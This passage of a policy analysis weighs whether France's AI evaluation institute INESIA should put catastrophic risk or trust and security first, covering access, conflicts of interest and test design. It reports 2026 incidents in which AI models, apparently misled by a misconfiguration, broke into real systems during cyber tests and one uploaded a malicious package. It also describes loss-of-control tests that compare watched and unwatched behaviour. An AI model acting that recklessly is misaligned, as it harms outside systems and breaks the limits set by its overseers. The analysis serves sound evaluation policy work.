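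However, French testers would not solve the problem of access. An American order cutting off foreign users would also cut off INESIA, and could cut off AISI. The sovereignty argument is therefore weakest for the closed American models that cause the most alarm.

On balance, the duplication argument is a good reason not to build a second AISI, but it doesn't justify having no frontier testers. A small team that could rerun part of a British test, question the British testers and examine open models would cost much less than a full programme. INESIA's own advice on priorities suggests starting with light tests whose results would change a French decision, such as whether ANSSI should warn hospitals and ministries.

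Mistral's models are an obvious first subject, but they are also the models for which France most needs a foreign check. Because the DGE promotes French business, other governments might doubt a reassuring report from INESIA. A second test in London or Singapore would be useful even if it repeated the French one exactly.

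## The arguments for and against putting catastrophic risk first

Very few people have argued in public about INESIA's mandate. French officials, researchers and executives have mostly discussed AI risk in general. Someone can believe that AI might cause a catastrophe and still want another body to test for that risk, so these views don't settle what INESIA should do.

The statements about INESIA come mostly from people who created it or work for its members, and they tend to emphasize trust in AI. At the launch, Clara Chappaz said the institute would help "to build trust" and let everyone use AI with confidence, according to Indiplomacy. LNE said INESIA had two purposes, national security and public trust, and called trust fundamental to the spread of AI. Inria's Fabien Le Voyer didn't want the institute limited to advanced systems.

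The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), or French Center for AI Safety, comes closest to arguing directly that INESIA should put catastrophic risk first. CeSIA was founded in Paris in March 2024. Shortly before the February 2025 summit, it wrote that it was advising the government on setting up a national evaluation laboratory. It also warned that many developers and politicians were oblivious to potentially catastrophic risks from AI, but it didn't propose how the laboratory should divide its effort.

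### The case for catastrophic risk

The simplest argument for putting catastrophic risk first is the scale of the possible harm. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an AI-aided disaster that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, enough to justify a serious programme. Some of these disasters, such as a pandemic, would also be irreversible, so a regulator could not respond as it does to a faulty medical product, by withdrawing it and learning from the failure.

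The value of INESIA's work on catastrophic risk, however, depends on how far that work would reduce the danger. If its tests cut the chance of disaster by 1%, they would save one expected life a year, and the same staff might save more lives by checking medical AI. If a French warning led a developer to fix a dangerous model, the case for focusing on catastrophic risk would be stronger. The argument from scale therefore depends heavily on INESIA's access to models and on whether foreign institutes already do the work.

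A second argument is that ordinary product testing doesn't look for catastrophic risk. A product tester takes the intended use, such as reading X-rays, and counts how often the system fails. But a dangerous capability is something the system does well that the seller never advertised. A model could pass every reliability test and still be able to plan an attack on a power grid. Someone has to test for such capabilities deliberately, though whoever does so needn't put those tests first.

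The third argument comes from incidents in 2026. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had given the models access to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal the behaviour, but judged it misaligned because the models discounted evidence that the environment was real and pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed break-ins by their own models.

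Cédric Gouy-Pailler, who runs an AI programme at the French public research body CEA, discusses a similar case in CEA's *Les grands modèles de langage sont-ils (aussi) des hackeurs ?* (2026). It was a security incident involving an OpenAI model evaluation and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. CEA is not a member of INESIA, so some of the relevant French expertise is outside the institute.

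These incidents are good evidence that models can cause harm nobody asked for when their testers make a mistake, but much weaker evidence that models will cause mass casualties. They also count slightly against a rushed French programme, because an INESIA team running models with their safeguards off could make the same configuration error.

CeSIA's *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand* adds a reason not to leave catastrophic risk to AI companies. It criticises Anthropic for dropping its promise not to train or deploy a model before showing that its safety measures were sufficient. It blames unregulated competition, in which even well-meaning companies won't accept the disadvantages of caution. The argument is about AI companies in general, so it supports having public testers, but not necessarily at INESIA. CeSIA has an interest in the question because its donors include foundations that fund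 work on catastrophic AI risk.

### What the AI Commission said about catastrophe

The best-known French case against alarm came from the French Artificial Intelligence Commission in March 2024, before INESIA existed. The Commission asked whether people should fear AI and answered "No", while urging vigilance. It saw nothing to suggest that AI would permanently shift the balance between cybercriminals and defenders, provided that the defenders used AI too. It also said that generative AI did not seem to make biological or chemical weapons easier to produce than an online search did. The Commission called an existential threat hypothetical and thought such a threat could not be "the alpha and omega" of policy. A parliamentary rapporteur took a similar position at the Assemblée nationale, preferring to understand AI rather than fear it.

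The Commission also confused two open letters. Its text describes the statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but the footnote cites the Future of Life Institute's letter of 22 March 2023, which called for a pause in training the most powerful models. The error is embarrassing in a chapter about extreme risks, but the Commission's reasoning doesn't depend on it.

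In the same chapter, the Commission called it essential for France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems to anticipate new risks, so it would be unfair to say it ignored catastrophic risk. Its position supports having frontier testers, but not putting their work ahead of everything else.

The larger weakness is that the Commission was judging "today's AI" in early 2024. For weapons, it relied on a RAND study of the models then available, which can't show what the models of late 2026 can do. For cyberattacks, its reassurance depended on defenders being able to use the technology. No French agency is known to have access to Claude Mythos 5, so France can't assume this condition is met.

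### The case for trust and security

The members' existing skills favour a trust and security mandate. For the February 2025 summit, ANSSI led a joint analysis of cyber risks, *Développer la confiance dans l’IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), with fellow members Inria, LNE and PEReN, as well as the data-protection authority and the defence ministry's AI agency. Foreign partners, including the German and Canadian cybersecurity agencies, signed the English version. INESIA's members could therefore produce useful work on trust and cybersecurity within days of the institute's launch.

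One counterargument is that the skills of INESIA's members reflect what the state needed before frontier models existed. If INESIA only does what its members already do well, it adds little to what they would have done without it.

Supporters of a trust and security mandate can also point to current harm. On 10 November 2026 an expert commission on generative AI and vulnerability gave Emmanuel Macron its report (Élysée, *Remise du rapport de la Commission d’experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités »*, 2026). Staff of the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a state advisory council, served as rapporteurs. The report, by Benyamina, Gaillard and colleagues, covers loss of independent judgement, emotional attachment to chatbots, social isolation, AI toys and risks to mental health. They treat the risk of handing one's thinking to a machine as documented and especially serious for minors. They also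 see educational benefits, which depend on how companies design the tools and how people use them.

The commission held 55 hearings and made 18 recommendations, according to Le Fil IA's *Pour rester en France, ChatGPT et Gemini pourraient devoir passer un examen* (2026), a summary of an article by the news site 01net. The most far-reaching recommendation would require consumer chatbots to pass an evaluation of their effects before they go on sale, much as medicines must, and again to stay on the market. Professional tools would be exempt.

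This proposal undercuts the argument from skills. Judging whether a chatbot harms a lonely teenager requires psychiatrists, psychologists and long studies of real users. None of INESIA's members specialises in this kind of work, although two of the commission's nine experts have posts connected with Inria. INESIA would have to borrow health experts for it, just as it would have to borrow biologists to test for weapons risk.

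Defenders of a frontier-risk mandate can answer that parents, doctors and courts see cases of harm to users, so regulators can respond. A biological attack might happen without any smaller attack first to learn from. But some harms to users are also hard to reverse. If children don't learn a skill because a chatbot always gives them the answer, schools may not notice until years later.

Another argument is economic. People and companies won't adopt AI they don't trust, and Chappaz and LNE both linked INESIA to building that trust. The AI Commission cited a 2023 Ipsos survey for the insurer AXA in which 68% of French respondents favoured a pause in AI development. Such a poll can support either mandate, because people who want a pause may be worried about unreliable chatbots, lost jobs or extinction, and a certificate of reliability would reassure only those worried about unreliable chatbots.

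Public trust is also an awkward goal for an evaluator, because a bad result that the public needs to know about may lower confidence in AI. INESIA could avoid this problem by aiming to inform people accurately and letting them decide how much to trust AI.

### Whether to believe the warnings

Some of the French resistance to a focus on catastrophe comes from distrust of the companies that talk about it most. In September 2026 Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, accused large American AI companies of using the safety debate to hide their negligence in developing and deploying powerful systems, according to *Arthur Mensch, PDG de Mistral AI, accuse les grandes entreprises mondiales*, an article on Developpez.com. He didn't want to slow the development of more capable models. His remarks concerned the industry in general, not INESIA.

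The break-ins partly support this argument. Anthropic's models were connected to the internet by a misconfiguration, which ordinary care could have prevented. But the models then ignored signs that their targets were real, and correcting the configuration would not have fixed that behaviour. The evidence of danger also no longer comes only from the companies, since a British public institute has watched two OpenAI models break into its hardest test network.

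Mensch has a commercial interest in his position, because Mistral competes with the companies he criticised and releases the weights of its most advanced model, a practice that strict rules on dangerous capabilities could restrict. The American companies have interests too, because they advertise a model's power when they warn about it, and costly safety rules can keep out smaller rivals. Mensch and CeSIA disagree about much else, but both accuse leading American companies of falling short on safety. If either is right, the state has reason to test the models itself.

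The DGE has a conflict of interest because it promotes French business and also helps to steer INESIA. If INESIA found that a Mistral model could help attackers, the DGE would have a reason to want the finding softened or delayed. No public evidence shows that it has interfered with a result. A trust and security mandate wouldn't remove the conflict, and might make it arise more often, because INESIA would test more ordinary French products, whereas most frontier models are foreign.

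The government could reduce the problem without removing the DGE. INESIA could publish its methods before testing, let the SGDSN alone decide on results that affect national security, and allow a foreign institute to repeat tests of French models. The DGE is also useful because it knows which companies are about to build a model into their products.

### One hacking test for both mandates

For cyberattacks, much of the work is the same under both mandates. For example, INESIA could build a copy of a regional hospital's computer network, isolate it from the internet and ask a model to break in.

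| Choice | To judge catastrophic risk | To protect hospitals and inform buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Off, to measure the model's full ability | On as well as off, to see what an ordinary user could do |
| Network | Progressively hardened until the model fails | Typical of real hospitals, old software included |
| Defenders | Absent at first, then present | Present, with the tools hospitals already have |
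| Main result | Whether the model can complete an attack alone, and at what cost | Which weaknesses it used and which measures stopped it |
| Likely recipients | SGDSN, foreign institutes, the developer | Hospitals, software suppliers, regulators |

Specialists have to build the network and check each run, which takes most of the effort but serves both purposes. Running the model again with different settings takes little extra effort.

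ENISA's tests of Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra assess the models' cyber risks, but Gouin-Peyrot reported that the EU also wanted to improve its own security.

The two mandates would lead to different choices when time is short. A frontier team would spend its last month making the network harder to attack, to find the limit of what the strongest model can do. A trust and security team would probably spend it testing more products or helping hospitals fix the weaknesses found in the first test. The teams would also disagree about whether to publish details of those weaknesses, which hospitals need but attackers could use.

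French reactions to Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic presented in April 2026, show how easily the two concerns merge. That month, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique published a short note, *IA & cybersécurité* (2026), which described responses running from panic to denial. The council placed the model in the long contest between attack and defence, and recommended basic security measures and keeping human experts. This trust and security advice, prompted by a frontier model, is still sensible, but the council wrote it before AISI's latest results, in which models got through a network with stronger controls. Testing would show which basic measures still work against the newest models.

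### Where cybersecurity stops helping

For biological misuse, the overlap is small. One way to measure how much a model helps is to give two groups the same task, let only one use the model, and have specialists grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. The difference in grades is an estimate of how much the model helped. ANSSI could keep the plans secret and the computers secure, but it couldn't judge whether the plans would work.

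Results from cyber tests are a poor guide to a model's ability in biological laboratory work, since a model may be excellent at finding software flaws and poor at lab work, or the reverse. Under a trust and security mandate, INESIA would have little reason to hire the biologists needed to test that ability.

Loss of control is closer to cybersecurity, though still mostly a separate subject. Evaluators test a model's hacking ability by telling it to break into a system. To test for loss of control, they observe what it does when breaking in would help with its task but nobody has authorised it. For example, they might leave a password in view, tell the model not to use it, and compare its behaviour when it appears to be watched and when it doesn't.

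Cybersecurity staff can help contain the model and log its actions. Interpreting those actions is harder, because the model may have misunderstood the instruction, guessed it was being tested or ignored a rule it understood. Anthropic's incidents began as hacking tests. They became evidence about control only because the company also examined how the models had treated signs that the targets were real, which a record of successful break-ins alone would not have shown.

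The choice of mandate matters least for cyberattacks and most for biological risks and loss of control. A trust and security institute with ANSSI among its members would probably test models' hacking ability anyway, but it could easily neglect the other two dangers for years.

### The government's changing emphasis

The government's emphasis has moved twice since early 2025. Britain had held a summit on AI safety, but France called its own an action summit, and much of the attention there went to investment. At a later hearing of the Assemblée nationale, one speaker cited €109 billion of private investment announced for France and €200 billion that the EU was to mobilise, and said the AI race had begun. This shift towards adoption didn't change INESIA's missions, which already combined security with reliability and regulation.

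Security became a top priority again in autumn 2026. According to Loupia, Macron put AI on a level with nuclear and space matters with the defence council of 14 October. He then invited practitioners, researchers and industrialists to a meeting on AI security at the Élysée on 9 November (Intelligence Online, *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle*, 2026).

That meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared standards and methods that keep pace with the models. They also called for quick progress on incident reporting and verification. Yet they said they aimed to lay the foundations for "safe adoption", a phrase that combines the language of both mandates. The translation problem also recurs in the French title, the Élysée's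 *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), which has only "sécurité" where the English has "safety and security".

The next day Macron received the report on chatbots and vulnerable users. By 3 December he was urging Europe to invest faster to keep up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Emmanuel Macron appelle l’Europe à accélérer ses investissements dans l’IA* (2026). Frontier risk had become one of the president's priorities but had not replaced the others.

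The government has announced no change to INESIA's remit after the summit, the defence council or the Élysée meeting. Defence councils meet in private, so the SGDSN may have received unpublished instructions. Acting on them would not require a new remit, because INESIA's mission on systemic risks and national security already allows it to test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
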